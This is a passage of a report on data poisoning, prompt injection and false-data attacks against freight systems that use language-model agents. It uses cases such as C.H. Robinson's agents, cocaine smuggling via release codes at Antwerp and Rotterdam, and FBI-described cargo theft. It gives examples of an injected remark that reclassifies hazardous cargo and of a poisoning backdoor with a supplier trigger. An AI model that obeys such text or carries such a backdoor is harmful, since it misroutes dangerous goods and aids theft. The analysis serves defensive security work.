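# Data poisoning and cyber-physical attacks on transport and supply-chain systems that use language models

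## How freight data and language models meet in a logistics system

A logistics system consists of the companies, documents and software that move goods from a seller to a buyer. Much of the work is clerical, such as copying shipping documents into another system, quoting prices, telling customers where their containers are, and instructing the next company along the route. Freight companies now use language models (often called LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language, for some of this work. Some companies also use agents, software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending an email or booking a truck.

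A cyber-physical attack works through computers or data and has physical effects, such as sending a container to the wrong warehouse or stopping a crane. Thieves have diverted cargo and intruders have halted port operations without involving a language model. Attacks on language models that bear on freight have mostly been carried out in laboratories. Whether those results carry over depends on what a freight company's language model reads and what it is allowed to change, so this section begins with the documents it reads.

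This example shipment is invented, but the documents and US rules are real. A factory near Shanghai sells a container of lithium-ion batteries to a company with a warehouse in Chicago. The container travels by ship to Los Angeles–Long Beach, by train to Chicago and by truck to the warehouse.

### From booking to delivery

The seller, or a freight forwarder who arranges transport for the seller, asks an ocean carrier for space on a ship. The carrier's confirmation is the booking, and the trucker and the terminal in Shanghai base their plans on it.

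Lithium batteries can burn, so they travel as dangerous goods and need a declaration. US federal regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR, make whoever offers the goods for transport responsible for it. eCFR's *Shipping Papers* requires that person to state the identification number, official shipping name, hazard class, total quantity, and number and type of packages. eCFR's *Carriage by Vessel* also requires a signed certificate from whoever packed the container, confirming that the packages were inspected before loading, that they are undamaged and secure, and that the container holds no incompatible goods.

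After that, people mostly copy what the shipper wrote. The carrier prepares a dangerous cargo manifest, which repeats the shipper's information and adds where each dangerous item is stowed on the ship. The rules require the two documents to match, and the person supervising the manifest's preparation signs that it is accurate to the best of his knowledge. During the voyage, the carrier must have the holds inspected at least once every 24 hours, weather permitting, unless they have automatic smoke or fire detection. Nobody has to open a container, so the ship's officers know about the batteries only from what the factory wrote.

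The carrier also issues the bill of lading, which records what it received, from whom, and where and to whom it must deliver. The buyer uses this document to claim the goods. The ship's general manifest lists all the cargo with its contents, weights and parties. For a ship bound for the United States, eCFR's *Inward foreign manifest* requires the carrier to send the cargo list to US customs 24 hours before loading in Shanghai. The list must cover all foreign cargo on board, whichever US port it is for, according to the customs rules on govinfo, the US government's publishing service. A separate rule on govinfo requires the carrier to send customs a stow plan, which shows where the containers are on the ship, within 48 hours after the ship leaves its last foreign port.

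Customs officers use these lists to decide what to inspect, but the companies that submit them have often not seen the goods. Under the manifest rule, a company that cannot reasonably verify what another party told it may submit what it reasonably believes to be true. A false document can bring civil penalties and a further $5,000 per violation under the carrier's bond. The system relies heavily on this liability, in place of physical inspection, to keep the lists accurate.

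In the United States, the buyer's customs broker files the customs entry. According to Flexport, a forwarder and broker, customs uses one form to release the shipment or send it for examination, and a second form, due within ten days of release, to set the duty. The eCFR requires the importer or its broker to certify that an electronic entry is true to the best of their knowledge. Meanwhile, a shoreside crane lifts the container off the ship and terminal staff move it to a stack in the yard, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics describes.

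The railway may accept the dangerous-goods information for the train to Chicago electronically. If it does, the shipping-paper rules require a procedure for the party that offered the goods to verify the transmitted hazard information, so on this leg someone who knows the cargo can check the copied data.

Which driver can collect a container depends on two records, the delivery order and the release code. The broker or forwarder usually prepares the delivery order, which names the trucking company and the delivery address. Maersk (2021), the Danish ocean carrier, takes delivery orders through its website. The release code, or pickup number, entitles a driver to collect the container. According to a National Academies Press guide to drayage, the short truck haul to or from a terminal, a driver collecting an import container usually needs such a number or another form of verification. COSCO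 Shipping's *Intermodal*, a help page from the Chinese carrier, states that certified users can find the number on its website, and that the trucker already has it when COSCO arranges the delivery itself.

CN's *Ingate & Outgate Process* describes the last step at a Chicago terminal of the Canadian railway CN. A kiosk prompts the driver for a six-digit pickup number and prints the gate ticket if all the information is valid. If something is wrong, an operator comes on the phone. Anyone who presents a valid number can therefore collect a container, subject to any identity checks the terminal adds. The highway rules in the eCFR bar the trucker from accepting the batteries without a shipping paper, so the factory's description reaches the warehouse, where staff follow it when storing the goods.

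### Where a language model may sit

Most of these records pass through a transport management system, the software a shipper or broker uses to book, route and track shipments. A language model can be connected to this system at several points, and where it is connected matters more than its general ability.

The most basic job for a language model is extracting data from documents. When the factory emails its declaration as a PDF, a model extracts the hazard class, weight and consignee and fills in the fields. The model is not used to make decisions about the container, but everyone downstream works from those fields and few will reopen the PDF. A model that answers email and telephone calls has a wider reach, because it responds to people whose identity it may be unable to confirm. If someone claiming to work at the Chicago warehouse asks for the arrival time, an answer that would be harmless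 to give a real employee could help a thief.

A model that selects routes has some influence over where the batteries go. If the rail terminal is congested, an agent might compare a later train with a truck from the coast and recommend one of them. Approving changes is the most sensitive job. If a message asks for delivery to another address, an agent that can amend the delivery order can send the truck there before any employee has read the message, whereas a clerk still makes the decision if the agent can only draft a reply. Commercial systems, including C.H. Robinson's freight agents in the United States, already do several of these jobs.

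### Four ways to corrupt the work

Record tampering means changing information in a stored shipment record, such as the destination or release code, without authority. On this shipment, an intruder logs in to the transport management system with a stolen password and replaces the Chicago warehouse's address with that of a rented yard. Any language model or clerk that later reads the record will pass on the wrong address. The attacker needs write access to the system, which can come from stolen credentials, a corrupt employee or a software flaw. The change lasts until somebody corrects the record, and the wrong address may still remain in delivery orders already sent.

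In a false-data attack, the attacker gives an agent false facts, with no instructions in them, and the agent takes a wrong action while following its ordinary procedure. For example, an email that seems to come from a warehouse might report that a flood has closed it until Monday, and the agent then diverts a shipment of batteries to an overflow site whose details the attacker also supplied. The attacker needs no login, only a channel that the agent reads and trusts, such as email, a telephone line or a web form. The false fact normally affects one decision, but it can affect later ones if the agent saves it in the shipment record, where the next reader has no reason to doubt it.

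False cargo data can mislead people too. The U.S. Coast Guard reported a fire at the Port of Los Angeles – Long Beach in a container due to sail for China six days later. The bill of lading listed "synthetic resins", but the container held used lithium-ion batteries, and the lack of a hazard marking complicated the firefighters' work. The Coast Guard's account doesn't involve a language model, and the harm would have been the same whether the false description was deliberate or a mistake. A model that correctly extracted "synthetic resins" from that bill of lading would still have recorded the wrong cargo.

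Prompt injection uses text in a document or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The remarks field of the battery shipment's packing list might contain a sentence telling the software to file the cargo as ordinary freight. A clerk would find the sentence odd and probably ignore it, whereas the flood story could deceive both the clerk and the model. The attacker again needs only a way to get the document to the model. The instruction can affect the model for as long as it is working on that document or conversation, and can do so again whenever a model opens the file.

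Data poisoning happens earlier, often long before anyone books the shipment. The attacker puts false or malicious examples into data that a model is trained on or later looks up. Suppose a software company trains its extraction model on old declarations, and some of them pair a particular supplier's batteries with a harmless cargo class. The trained model then misclassifies that supplier's batteries but handles other shipments correctly. This is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present.

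Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) describe the basic attack in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The attacker alters a subset of the training examples and their labels, but the model is meant to keep performing well on clean data so that the victim doesn't become suspicious. An accuracy test on ordinary declarations is therefore a weak defence. The review also distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains a model on bad data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. A freight company that downloads a ready-made model is exposed to both.

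The poisoner needs access to the training data, the training process or a reference file, but not to the battery shipment. A poisoned model stays poisoned for as long as the company uses it, possibly even through later updates. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" for how well an attack survives changes such as further training on clean data. A poisoned reference file, such as a list of approved delivery addresses, is easier to repair because correcting it removes the cause without any retraining.

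Real attacks can mix these methods. The flood email may lead the agent to change the destination in the transport management system, and the record then looks exactly as it would if an intruder had changed it with a stolen login. Better password control would have stopped the intruder but not the email attack, because the agent already had permission to make the change.

### The Purdue model and the reach of a record

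The targets so far have been records and the models that read them. Cranes, signals, conveyors and ship engines, by contrast, run on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort these computers with the Purdue model, which ranks systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security bodies, representing seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance applies the Purdue model to artificial intelligence. The table summarizes its levels and examples of AI use; the container-terminal examples are illustrations that do not come from CISA.

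| Level | Systems | Example in a container terminal | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Crane motors and position sensors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller on one crane | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, with operator screens | The crane operator's display | Early warning of equipment faults |
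| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Monitoring of all the yard equipment | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Bookings, email, customs filings | Language models and agents for business processes |

According to CISA's guidance, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the equipment below, though individual sites may differ. The guidance also lists prompt injection among the security risks of AI-enabled systems, and much of its advice is about keeping such systems from becoming a path into the equipment.

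In the Shanghai example, every language model sits at level 4 or 5, with no connection to a crane. This limits what an attacker can do through a model, but a false record can still cause physical harm because people and machines act on it. A truck driver goes to the address on the delivery order. The kiosk prints a ticket for a valid number. A stowage planner keeps certain dangerous goods at least 2.4 metres from heated ship structures, as the vessel rules require, but only if the record identifies them as goods that need the distance. If a model has recorded batteries as resins, these people and devices can all work as intended and still put the container in the wrong place.

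A cyberattack can disrupt physical operations by damaging equipment or by leading the operator to shut down. Two older attacks from outside freight did this without needing a language model. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, a survey by Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), describes Stuxnet, malicious software that manipulated the controllers of uranium centrifuges and destroyed equipment. The survey also cites the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, after which the operator's shutdown disrupted fuel supplies across the US East Coast without any such sabotage.

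A false record can send a working truck to the wrong yard or place flammable cargo beside cargo it should be kept away from, because staff and equipment routinely act on paperwork. But a false record cannot by itself make a crane exceed the limits built into its controller, since an attacker would have to get from the business network into the crane's control system.

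## What C.H. Robinson's freight agents read and decide

C.H. Robinson is a US freight broker and forwarder that arranges transport for 75,000 customers but owns very little transport equipment. According to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), the company managed about 37 million shipments in 2025 and had more than 450,000 contract carriers on its platform. It depends on those carriers to report where shipments are, and the filing lists that dependence as a business risk.

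The company also confirms in the filing that it uses language models to quote prices, process orders and set appointments. Its agents work inside Navisphere, its transport management system. The deployment is live, but the performance figures below are the company's own claims to customers and investors, and it has a commercial interest in making its agents look capable and well supervised.

### From emailed quotes to whole shipments

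C.H. Robinson started with email. Microsoft's *C.H. Robinson overcomes decades-old barriers to automate the logistics industry* (2024) describes software, built with language models from Microsoft's cloud service, that sorted incoming emails, pieced together the details, found missing information and then took the action an employee would have taken. Customers were sending tens of thousands of emails a day.

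In January 2026, C.H. Robinson announced two agents for missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where one truck carries freight from up to 20 shippers. One agent calls the carrier to ask what happened, and the other decides what to do next. The company claims the agents automate 95% of these checks and have cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. By March, C.H. Robinson (2026) was referring to "hundreds" of agents, although it had reported just over 30 in its annual report a month earlier. The two counts probably use different definitions of an agent.

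Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world’s first AI tech* (2026) carries the company's June announcement that its technology autonomously handles 92% of "4PL" shipments, from creating the order to paying the carrier. In 4PL, or fourth-party logistics, a shipper hires another company to run its transport department. Jordan Kass, who heads the 4PL division, told FreightWaves in *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* that software called the Lean AI Planner handles these shipments and that the 92% refers to his division's 4PL customers, so the figure is not a share of the company's 37 million shipments. The announcement gives no shipment count and does not define "autonomously", so a shipment on which an employee corrected one field may or may not count.

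In October, C.H. Robinson extended the agents to ocean freight, air freight and customs. The company claims they have produced over 80,000 price quotes for more than 3,600 customers, each in two or three minutes. An ocean quote used to take two to three days. Agents for ocean bookings went live in China in August, but the company says it has "more work to do" before they cover every step.

### Who can write what the agents read

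The table combines these announcements with a slide presentation from May, C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI* (2026), which shows the trucking agents step by step. The third column is an inference from the kind of message each agent reads. "Not stated" means the company's description of that agent mentions no person at that point.

| Agent | What it reads | Who outside the company can write that input | What it can do | Where a person intervenes |
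|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck quotes | Emailed requests | Customers, or someone using a customer's mailbox | Price the load and email the quote | Account team sets the pricing strategy beforehand and gives feedback afterwards |
| Orders | Emailed shipment requests | Customers, or someone using a customer's mailbox | Create the order in the company's system | Account team sets up and maintains the order models |
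| Appointments | Order requests | Customers | Choose and request a pickup or delivery time, after which the load goes on the load board | Account team configures each location |
| Pickup calls | Carriers' spoken answers | Whoever answers the carrier's telephone | Collect the pickup status for the tracking record | Staff manage exceptions |
| Pickup decisions | Results of the calls | The same person, indirectly | Decide the next step | Staff manage exceptions |
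| Ocean and air quotes | Shippers' requests and outside data, including fees | Shippers, terminals and other suppliers of data | Suggest ports and routes, set a price and send the quote | Not stated |
| Terminal fees | Terminal websites and emailed fee notices | Terminals, or someone who imitates their email or alters their website | Supply current fees for quotes | Not stated |
| Ocean bookings | Booking requests and customer preferences | Customers' suppliers | Process the request | Staff handle steps not yet automated |
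| Customs documents | More than four dozen document types | Shippers, carriers and government agencies | Extract data for the customs file | Customs brokers check validity and compliance |
| Planner | Shipment data and other agents' work | All of the above, indirectly | Run a shipment from order to carrier payment | Not stated |

In the quote and order rows, people act before or after the transaction. C.H. Robinson says a quote takes 32 seconds and an order takes 90 seconds, and its *What Is Lean AI?* reports that the orders agent handles 5,500 truckload orders a day. Judging from this speed and volume, employees are unlikely to read every email before the software acts on it.

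The descriptions omit the two details that would matter most to a thief: how the software confirms who sent an email, and whether any agent can change the delivery address on an existing order. The company may well have controls for both and good reason not to publish them. The table therefore shows where false information could enter, but not how often it would get through.

### A false terminal fee

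The fee agent is the clearest example of an agent that relies on what outsiders publish. Mike Short, the company's president of global forwarding, explained its purpose using a shipment from Shanghai. One agent first has to work out which of two ports the shipper means. The 43 terminals charge different fees, which change constantly. The fee agent checks the terminals' websites every day and monitors email for fee notices, so employees in two time zones don't have to call every terminal for every quote.

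Suppose someone attempts a false-data attack by forging a notice that lowers one terminal's fee from $300 to $100 a container (the amounts are invented). If the agent accepts the figure, the pricing agents use it in the next quote, and within minutes the customer has an offer that is $200 too low per container. C.H. Robinson then has to absorb the difference, which is $10,000 on 50 containers, or ask the customer for more money.

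The error might not last long. The agent also reads the terminal's website, so it would expose the forgery if it compared the two figures rather than keeping the latest one. The company has not said which source takes precedence. If the agent missed the forgery, the terminal's invoice would reveal the true fee after the first containers had moved.

A forged increase might instead lead the customer to reject the inflated quote and book with a competitor. It could also affect the route if the software weighs fees when it chooses a port. This is more speculative, because the October announcement mentions the pickup location and the frequency of sailings as factors in that choice, but not fees. In either case the likely harm is lost money or a less suitable port, and a false fee wouldn't give anyone the right to collect a container.

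### A false pickup status

A wrong pickup status can affect the movement of goods more directly. In the company's slides, the agent asks a carrier whether it collected a shipment the day before. The carrier may confirm the pickup and give a time, say the goods were not ready, or give another answer. The software then updates the tracking record, works out the next step, or leaves the exception to staff.

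If the carrier wrongly confirms the pickup, the record shows freight in transit while the pallets are still on the shipper's dock. Nothing prompts the software to send another truck, and the customer plans around a delivery that will not arrive. The record stays wrong until someone notices the pallets on the dock or finds them missing at the destination. If a thief has taken the goods, the false confirmation would delay the search for them.

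The opposite error is to send a truck for freight that has already gone. Greg West, the company's vice president for less-than-truckload shipping, described this as a familiar problem before the company used agents. When employees could not determine a shipment's status, they offered the load to carriers again, and the next driver often found that the goods were still not ready or that another truck had taken them. The wasted stop can also delay other shippers' freight on a shared truck.

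A false status can affect more than the shipment it describes. C.H. Robinson sends its missed-pickup data to carriers every day so that they can find weak terminals and adjust their schedules. A second system, the Lean AI Engineer, studies the Planner's results and adapts its logic. As of June, the company planned to have this system detect carriers whose performance was declining. One false status would hardly matter in data of this size, but a long run of them could make a reliable carrier look unreliable.

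The telephone is probably harder for an outsider to exploit than the fee inbox, because the agent places the call. If it dials a number from the company's own carrier records, an impostor would first have to control that number or get a false one into the records. Errors can also happen without an impostor. FreightWaves notes that confirmations of completed pickups sometimes get lost between systems, so a deliberate lie about a pickup would be mixed in with many innocent errors of the same kind.

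### The company's account of human oversight

C.H. Robinson presents its agents as help for its staff. In the company's second-quarter results (C.H. Robinson, 2026), Arun Rajan, its chief strategy and innovation officer, denies that the aim is "taking people out of the process". His claim has some support in the customs work, where software sorts the documents, extracts the data and requests whatever is missing, while the company's customs brokers handle validation and compliance. The company reports a 23% saving in time so far, which suggests people still do much of the job.

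The manual process was not a strong safeguard either, because an employee who phoned a carrier about a missed pickup had to rely on what the carrier said. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, chief financial officer Damon Lee said that staff in the North American trucking division used to answer only 60% to 65% of about 600,000 quote requests a year, whereas the agent answers all of them. Software that follows up on every missing confirmation may well catch honest errors that a busy office would not have checked.

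This arrangement is weak because staff who handle exceptions see only the cases that the software treats as exceptional. A forged fee within the usual range, or a confident answer that the truck came at noon, gives the software no obvious reason to involve a person. Account teams set the pricing strategy for the quoting agent, but Lee also described a pricing tool that tests its strategy within minutes and adjusts it hundreds of times a day, so the software makes most of the changes toward the goal people set.

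Kass went further in June, when he said that the combined Planner and Engineer would "heal itself when something breaks" without a human noticing first. He was talking about disrupted shipments, not deception. Automatic repair makes sense for a late truck, since the delay shows up in the data. It would do little about a false record that looks normal, because the repair would rely on the same record. A person asked to approve the action might also miss the problem without another source to check.

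### How far other freight companies have gone

Flexport makes similar claims for its agents. In a February 2026 announcement, it contrasted itself with companies whose software makes recommendations but cannot "move a container, file a customs entry, or recover a duty refund". Its agents choose container routes using sailing schedules, service routings, carrier reliability and contract prices. An outsider would probably find this data harder to alter than an email inbox, but one bad schedule in a shared dataset could affect many routes.

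Other large companies are also building agents and other AI tools. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that the logistics technology providers project44 and FourKites had built sets of agents and that Maersk had launched an AI customs tool in June. WiseTech Global, whose freight management software is the most widely used among global forwarders, was building agents for customs, tracking and accounting. Many brokers use AI for narrower jobs. FreightWaves found that most companies showing their technology at a brokers' trade meeting in April 2025 talked about AI, often for reading invoices or turning phone calls into data. These reports show wide interest, but they do not measure how much of the world's freight involves a language model or how often one acts without approval.

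### Reports of manipulated agents

C.H. Robinson says in its annual report that attacks such as ransomware and phishing "have occurred in the past". The report also lists security among the risks of using AI, but its risk discussion does not link any past attack to an agent. The company's announcements about the agents do not mention any being manipulated, though the company would be unlikely to disclose that in a sales announcement.

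Even a complete lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody had misled a freight agent. A quote that is $200 too low or a truck sent to an empty dock looks like an everyday mistake, and a company has little reason to publicize it. C.H. Robinson also warns in its annual report that it may not immediately detect a cyber incident, and a false fee notice involves no break-in for security software to detect.

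The theft of a whole truckload is harder to overlook because the owner and the insurer will want to know what happened, so a lack of reports would be stronger evidence that no such attack had occurred. But an investigator who finds a changed delivery address may record only the change and the account that made it, not whether a clerk or a language model acted on the false message.

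## Container records misused at Antwerp and Rotterdam

Drug traffickers have exploited container records at Rotterdam and Antwerp, Europe's two busiest ports, since about 2011. They broke into computers or bribed staff, and police and courts have documented much of how they did it. No account of these cases involves a language model, but the traffickers wanted the kind of records that freight companies now let language models read and sometimes change.

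A trafficker who hides cocaine in a genuine importer's container, usually without the importer's knowledge, has to get it out before the importer finds it. By reading the container's record, the trafficker can learn where the container is and whether it is ready. With a stolen release code, the trafficker's driver can collect the container. Traffickers can also tamper with records, for example by replacing the trucking company named on an order, so that terminal staff act on false information. News reports often fail to distinguish these methods, although there is much less evidence of tampering than of reading.

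### The Antwerp intrusions of 2011 to 2013

According to BBC News' *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack*, investigators think the first known attack on the port began in June 2011 and lasted two years. A Dutch-based trafficking group was behind it. Europol, the EU's police agency, described an online market where such groups hire hackers.

The Dutch Public Prosecution Service announced in June 2013 that the gang had hacked the websites of two large container terminals to track its drugs (Softpedia, 2013). The gang also emailed malicious software to shipping companies to record what their staff typed. After the emails were discovered and firewalls were installed, the intruders got into the building and attached recording devices to the computers, according to ASIS International's *Hackers Turn to Cargo Crime* (2014).

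The stolen data gave the gang's drivers the location of a container and the security code needed to release it, according to Ti Insight, a logistics research firm. Police seized two tons of cocaine and heroin, a machine gun and a suitcase holding $1.7 million, Vice reported. The evidence that the gang read records and stole codes is good, but it comes from police and prosecutors and dates from when fifteen people were still awaiting trial.

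ASIS International also claims that the hackers manipulated container data to make the cargo appear to be harmless goods such as bananas and timber. The other accounts describe only the tracking and collection of containers. Ti Insight says the containers came from legitimate shippers. If so, the records probably listed real cargo, and the gang had little need to alter them. The case is therefore weak evidence of record tampering.

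### The Dutch hacker's conviction and appeal

In a later case, a Dutch court sentenced a hacker from Rotterdam to ten years in prison in 2022. *Inside Job*, an investigation by the crime-reporting network OCCRP, reconstructs his work in detail from the court records. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to seven years because the appeal had taken too long and because it acquitted him of involvement in one large cocaine shipment, according to Security.NL's *Cel voor man die malware op systeem Antwerps havenbedrijf liet installeren*. He has appealed again, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*.

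The acquittal probably concerns the clearest example of record tampering. In February 2020, police in Costa Rica found 3.8 metric tons of cocaine in a container of decorative plants. The 2022 court found that the hacker had forged a transport order that included the container's release code, and had cancelled the legitimate trucking company. Security.NL does not identify the shipment behind the acquittal, but the Costa Rican shipment is much larger than the other one OCCRP describes. The cancellation should therefore count as an allegation that one court accepted and a higher court probably did not.

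The Costa Rican police noticed that the container's weight differed from the declared weight, so they did not need to find the forged order. The hacker could not correct this discrepancy from a computer in Rotterdam.

The appeal court did convict him over 210 kilograms of cocaine in a container of wine, which Dutch authorities intercepted in Rotterdam in September 2020. The Record reports that he helped create fake emails and transport orders and told accomplices how to register the container in Portbase, the Dutch ports' system for managing container movements. Paganini (2026) also describes forged Portbase records in *Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking*. In both accounts, the gang prepared false paperwork to collect the container rather than breaking in and altering an existing order. An unidentified member of the group chat had supplied the container's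 details.

Days later the hacker turned to a terminal in Antwerp. Someone offered an office clerk there €10,000 to plug a USB stick into her work computer. The stick gave him remote access from 18 September 2020 until at least 24 April 2021, and he repeatedly opened the terminal's container management software. OCCRP reports that he visited pages on containers, vehicles, staff passes and drivers.

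The hacker boasted of having "total control", including over gates and access passes. The passages of the judgment that Paganini quotes do not support this, since his attempts to take over an administrator's account probably failed. Northwave, the Dutch security firm that examined the intrusion, thought the container software would have let him generate release codes himself, but the 2022 court noted no evidence that he took part in any trafficking attempt after the hack. He therefore had access to records at Antwerp for about seven months and a possible way to get release codes, which he may never have used.

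It was also fairly crude. Ken Munro, a British security consultant who reviewed the details for OCCRP, said the activity would have triggered plenty of alerts if the terminal's systems had been set up to detect it.

### Why a release code worked like a bearer ticket

The ports call container release codes PIN codes. According to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024), under Rotterdam's old procedure the shipping line emailed a code to its customer, companies often shared it widely along the supply chain, and anyone who had it could in principle use it to collect the container.

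A code is easier to steal than a paper ticket because a thief can copy it without taking the original. The importer notices nothing until its own driver finds the container gone. Drivers also had to show other documents, according to OCCRP, which explains why the Rotterdam hacker forged transport orders. But a forger who already had the container's details could fake those documents, so they proved little about the driver.

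Much code theft needed no hacking because many people could leak a code. OCCRP reports that up to 10,000 people in a single shipping company could see the codes, and that criminals paid between €20,000 and €300,000 for one. Jan Janse, Rotterdam's seaport police chief, told OCCRP that criminals obtained such information mainly by corrupting staff, and that they sometimes threatened employees' children.

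The port authorities noticed the problem in 2018, when reports of containers disappearing or arriving at the wrong address increased. European police believe that traffickers have since used code fraud to move at least 200 metric tons of cocaine through Rotterdam and Antwerp. The true amount is hard to determine because some drivers unload the drugs and then deliver the container to its rightful importer, who has no reason to report a theft.

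### Release to a verified company

Both ports responded by replacing the code with a right to collect that belongs to a named company.

Antwerp's system, Certified Pick up, started in January 2021 by showing companies whether the shipping line, customs and the terminal had each released a container, while codes remained in use. Port of Antwerp-Bruges' *Phased roll-out for Certified Pick up in the port of Antwerp* describes the next phase, in which a company receives the release right, a transport operator then receives the right to pick up the container, and the terminal hands it over based on identity. The port made the system mandatory from 15 January 2024. ONE's *Import Container Release Process*, a notice from a container line to its customers, adds that a container becomes available only after the transport operator's identity has been confirmed.

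Rotterdam's Secure Chain works similarly. The shipping line passes the right to collect a container to the shipper or forwarder through Portbase, rather than emailing a code that someone else could read. Each holder must explicitly pass that right to the next company until it reaches a truck, rail or barge operator. Only that operator can announce its visit to the terminal and collect the container, according to Portbase's *Secure Chain*.

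The port introduced the system by region, starting with containers from Latin America in April 2024 and ending with the Far East and Oceania in February 2025. The gate check took longer to introduce. In June 2025, International Transport Journal's *Maasvlakte completes secure chain rollout* (2025) reported that all the deep-sea terminals in Rotterdam's outer port were comparing the company code on a driver's CargoCard with the company registered in Portbase. A copied container number is of little use there unless the driver also has a card from the right company.

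This makes the registration more valuable to a thief. A corrupt forwarder, or someone using the forwarder's login, could transfer the right to a trucking company that works for the traffickers. But every transfer has to go through the platform under a company's account, which should give investigators more evidence than a copied code would.

### Smaller seizures and other smuggling methods

Portbase's *End to fraud-sensitive PIN codes for all intercontinental import containers* reports that more than 1.1 million containers had gone through Secure Chain by the time the last regions joined, and claims a demonstrable benefit for the port's resilience. The container count shows that companies use the system, but not how many thefts it prevented.

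Dutch authorities found 11,466 kilograms of cocaine in the port of Rotterdam in 2025, down from 25,900 in 2024, according to Blik op Nieuws' *2025*, a report on the year's drug finds. This was the fourth annual fall in a row, so the decline began about two years before Secure Chain covered its first region. Seizures depend on where officers look, and the authorities warn that finding less cocaine does not mean less is being traded.

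The authorities believe that measures like these have made smuggling through the port harder, and that traffickers have adapted. They report shifts to other ports, a return to older methods, and cocaine mixed into cargo that is difficult to scan, such as nearly 2,900 kilograms in barrels of fruit juice. They don't specify the older methods, but according to OCCRP, when smugglers had no codes, they sent crews into the port to break open containers, or hid people inside other containers to wait for the drugs.

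Rotterdam's officers also found 109 drug consignments of under 100 kilograms in 2025, the same number as the year before, often hidden behind an inspection hatch or beside a refrigeration motor. A worker inside the terminal could remove a package that size without moving the container, and a check on who drives the container away would not catch this. Blik op Nieuws' *Samen sterker tegen havencriminaliteit*, an account of a meeting of Dutch and Belgian prosecutors, calls it an open secret that drug smuggling rarely happens without inside help.

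### The flaws in Bluspark's platform

Identity checks depend on the software that stores the identities and permissions. In January 2026, the security researcher Eaton Zveare disclosed serious flaws in a different kind of system, BLUVOYIX, an ocean-freight platform from the US company Bluspark Global. Eaton Works' *I'm The Captain Now* (2026), which Zveare wrote, states that hundreds of the world's largest companies use the platform. The software did not check whether requests came from an authorised user, and an outsider could create an administrator account with access to every customer's data and shipments.

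NIST, the US standards agency, lists the administrator-account flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0, assigned by the body that registered the flaw. Fox News' *Major US shipping platform left customer data wide open* reports that the exposed data included decades of shipment records, that the platform used plaintext passwords, and that Zveare had trouble alerting the company after finding the problem in October. Bluspark has since fixed five flaws.

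Zveare showed that the records were exposed, but not that a criminal had read or changed them, and no cargo theft has been publicly linked to the flaws. The Antwerp hacker had access to one terminal's systems for months and probably never gained administrator rights, whereas a visitor to Bluspark's platform could have gained them across many companies' shipments. A criminal who did so could have changed a shipment's destination from an account that looked legitimate. Detecting the change would require comparing the record with other copies.

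### What a language model would change

None of these cases tested a language model, so what follows is inference. If a shipping line had used an agent to answer emails about containers while release codes were still in force, and the agent could look up those codes, traffickers would have had another way to obtain them, through a system that any outsider could email. A trafficker who might otherwise have paid a clerk €20,000 could have sent the agent a convincing email from a forwarder's hijacked mailbox, and tried again the next day if it failed.

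An agent has some advantages over a clerk. Nobody can bribe or threaten it, and the shipping line can limit its access far more tightly than it limited access for thousands of employees. An agent that can see only whether a container is ready cannot disclose a code, even if an email persuades it to try. A container's location and readiness would still be useful to a trafficker with a crew inside the port, so the agent should not give that information to everyone who asks.

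Permission to amend records is more dangerous, especially with identity-based release. Suppose a forwarder's agent can choose which trucking company receives the right to collect a container. In a false-data attack, a thief might send the agent an ordinary-looking message saying that the usual trucker has broken down and another company will take the job. If the agent made the change, the gate would compare the new driver's card with the new record and find a match, so the thief would not need a stolen code or administrator rights.

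The forwarder could let the agent draft the transfer but have an employee call the usual trucker, on a number already on file, before approving it. That call would expose the invented breakdown. It would not help if the trucker the forwarder originally hired was an impostor, and many cargo thieves in North America get loads by impersonating truckers.

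## Stolen identities and changed destinations in North American trucking

Brokers in North America find many of their trucks on load boards, online marketplaces where carriers (trucking companies) bid for the freight that brokers post. A broker may know the winning carrier only by its registration, email address and telephone number. A thief who takes over those details can win a load in the carrier's name and send it somewhere else.

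These thefts matter because AI agents are starting to do the clerical work that the thieves exploit, although the published accounts do not mention a language model on the victim's side.

### The scheme in the FBI's notice

The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), a public notice dated 30 April, describes thefts going back to at least 2024. They usually start with an email that seems to come from a broker and asks a carrier to open an agreement or respond to a complaint. A link in the email leads to software that gives the thieves control of the carrier's computers.

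The thieves use the accounts they find there to post fake loads, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and infect the carriers that reply. They also bid on real loads in the hijacked carrier's name. When they win one, they double-broker it, meaning they pass it to another driver, and give that driver a manipulated bill of lading and a new destination. The FBI calls these drivers "partially unwitting". The goods then move to a truck whose driver is part of the theft. Some thieves contact the broker again to demand a ransom for the load's location.

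The thieves also change the carrier's contact details at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US agency that registers trucking companies, and update the carrier's insurance information so that they can take loads in its name that it previously did not accept. Even a broker who looks up the carrier's number in the agency's records may therefore call the thieves. The real carrier may suspect nothing until brokers ask it about missing loads it never booked.

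### How the intruders get in

*Remote access, real cargo*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes three ways attackers broke in: they posted fake loads from hijacked load-board accounts, inserted malicious links into existing email conversations, and emailed larger carriers and brokers directly. Proofpoint saw nearly two dozen campaigns in about two months from August 2025, and the largest sent more than 1,000 messages.

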